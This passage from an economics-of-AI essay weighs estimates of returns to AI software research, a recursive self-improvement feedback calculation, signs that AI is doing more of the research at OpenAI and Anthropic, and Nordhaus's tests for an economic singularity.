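The growth rate of software efficiency is also very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that efficiency now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Using tenfold instead of threefold would roughly double r.

| Software and measure of research input | r |
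|---|---|
| Chess, number of tests | 0.83 |
| Four other fields, number of authors | medians above 1 |
| Language models, number of papers | above 1 |
| Language models, OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 |
| The same, with tenfold progress a year | 2.0 |
| The same, with threefold progress and fixed computing for experiments | 0.32 |
| The same, with tenfold progress and fixed computing for experiments | 0.67 |

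Some of the measured progress may have come from training larger models rather than from research. Ho describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older neural network design. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation in a small training run and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. Researchers invented it once, and companies then gained more from it each time they trained a larger model. These extra gains would stop if the stock of computers were fixed, so estimates of r that credit them to research are too high.

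Much of the rest may come from better training data. AI might improve data without larger training runs, so this part of the progress could continue without more computing hardware. Given these points, Ho considers an explosion driven by software alone less likely than he did before, but he doesn't rule it out.

Davidson arrives at a median r of 1.2 by adjusting such estimates by hand. His last adjustment lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2 because he expects returns to fall as software approaches physical limits. The size of this adjustment depends on his guess that software could still improve by a factor of about ten billion. Because the adjustments are so large and the result is so close to the threshold of 1, the estimate is weak evidence about whether the true value is above or below it.

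### A calculation for the whole research loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strongly better AI speeds up AI research. In their model, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if

r × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of software efficiency on capability) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single scale. Comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them suggests that a 1% gain in software efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points, which makes the third term 6.5. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. The middle term must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to increase research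 effort by at least about 15%.

One estimate of the feedback's strength comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point.

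The product of the three terms is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. A 1% improvement in software would lead to another 0.56%, which would lead to another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original improvement. This is strong feedback, but each round is smaller than the last. For the loop to sustain itself, Anthropic's staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive over the same period.

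The result depends heavily on the inputs. The table repeats the calculation for different rates of software progress. The last column assumes that people account for a third of research effort, so making them four times as productive increases total effort by only 59%.

| Software progress per year | r | Strength if research is 4 times as productive | If 2 times | If only staff are 4 times as productive |
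|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 3-fold | 1 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

With Ho's tenfold rate and the fourfold gain, the loop would already be above the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and technical workers in another 2026 survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The last column is more realistic than the third because Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity, not the output of all research, and research also needs computers. The loop is therefore probably still too weak to sustain itself, though nobody can say by how much.

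Research budgets provide another check. If companies spend their money efficiently, an input's share of spending shows roughly how much research depends on it. Estimates from 2023 suggest that raising a model's score by one point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of it. At 30%, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold of 0.15. At 15%, even spending the entire budget would fall just short. No company publishes the share it spends on running AI, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. Either the 9% is too high or the 2023 estimates no longer apply.

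In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The calculation leaves out the money that better AI brings in, which would strengthen the feedback. It concerns AI's ability to improve AI, which could rise quickly without a similar rise in AI's ability to do other work.

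### Signs that AI is doing more of the research

The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of the latest models is probably larger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Its median researcher used close to $0 worth of AI a day in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026). At $600 a day, a researcher would use about $150,000 worth of AI in 250 working days. However, research may not have sped up in proportion to this spending.

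According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares research decisions made by people and AI. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic's engineers were also merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, but line counts don't measure how useful the code is.

Anthropic later reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August 2026. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this figure, so it may be biased towards crediting AI. The company had not found a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This is compatible with the 26% figure, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only 35% faster. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace in this way.

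### From written code to software people use

Software developers adopted AI early, so their output is a good test of whether faster work leads to more finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the number of commits, or saved changes, made by developers who started using AI tools with the number made by similar developers who hadn't.

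| AI tools in use | Increase in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Also interactive coding agents | 140% |
| Also autonomous coding agents | 180% |

Releases of finished software rose by only 30%. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which implies that AI is a poor replacement for the work people still do.

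If coding and all the other work combine with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, and 2.8 times as much coding raises releases by 30%, then unlimited coding would raise them by only about 33%. Much larger gains would require developers to speed up design, testing and review as well.

Estimates for coding itself also vary. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a program trained to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised code contributions by only 3.6%. Many developers in such a broad sample use AI little or not at all, and the study appeared in January 2026, before the newest tools. The 3.6% is closer to an average for the whole profession, whereas the 180% applies to people who have adopted every generation of tool.

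### Reinvestment in computing power

The total computing power of the world's AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. AI companies' revenue has also roughly tripled each year, but most of the money these companies spend comes from investors rather than customers. The link from AI's output to its computing power therefore depends largely on what investors expect AI to earn. If investors lowered their expectations, the growth in computing power could slow even while AI kept improving.

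Computing power can't triple every year for long unless AI makes the whole economy much larger. If chip prices halve every two and a half years, as they did when Erdil and Besiroglu made their estimate, increasing computing power 3.3-fold each year requires spending about 2.5 times as much each year. Spending that started at 1% of output would equal all of output in about five years. Long before then, output would have to start growing much faster or the growth of computing would have to slow.

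Local opposition is also slowing construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If the whole loop were strong, it would eventually appear in ordinary economic statistics. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of this before the recent advances in AI. In his model, growth speeds up if information technology can easily replace other inputs and keeps getting cheaper, because firms then use more and more of it. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six tests.

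| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity grows faster | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising slowly |
| Capital gets much cheaper | Prices were falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital grows faster than output | It did not |
| Information technology makes up most of the capital stock | Its share was rising slowly |
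| Wages grow faster | Their growth was slowing |

Only the shares of capital and of information technology were moving toward the levels a singularity would require, and both would have taken about a century to reach them. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, at least not before 2100.

The rapid growth in AI chips suggests that information technology now passes its test more clearly than it did then. But this is the least demanding of the six tests, because investors can buy a lot of chips before anyone knows whether the chips will raise output.

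Capital's share of income would react much more slowly. Suppose machines can replace labour fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, and capital now earns 35% of income. If capital per worker grew by 10% a year, capital's share would take about 140 years to reach 90%. At 30% a year, it would still take almost 50 years. A capital share that has barely changed would therefore be weak evidence against an acceleration that began only recently.

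Productivity should respond sooner, but most executives report no effect yet. In a 2026 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years.

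These expectations amount to gains of a little under 0.5% a year in productivity and less than 0.3% a year in output. The productivity gain compares with growth of 1.7% a year in American income per person since 1820. If firms everywhere gained this much output, and world output otherwise grew at its 2000–2019 average of 3.7% a year, total growth would be about 4% a year.
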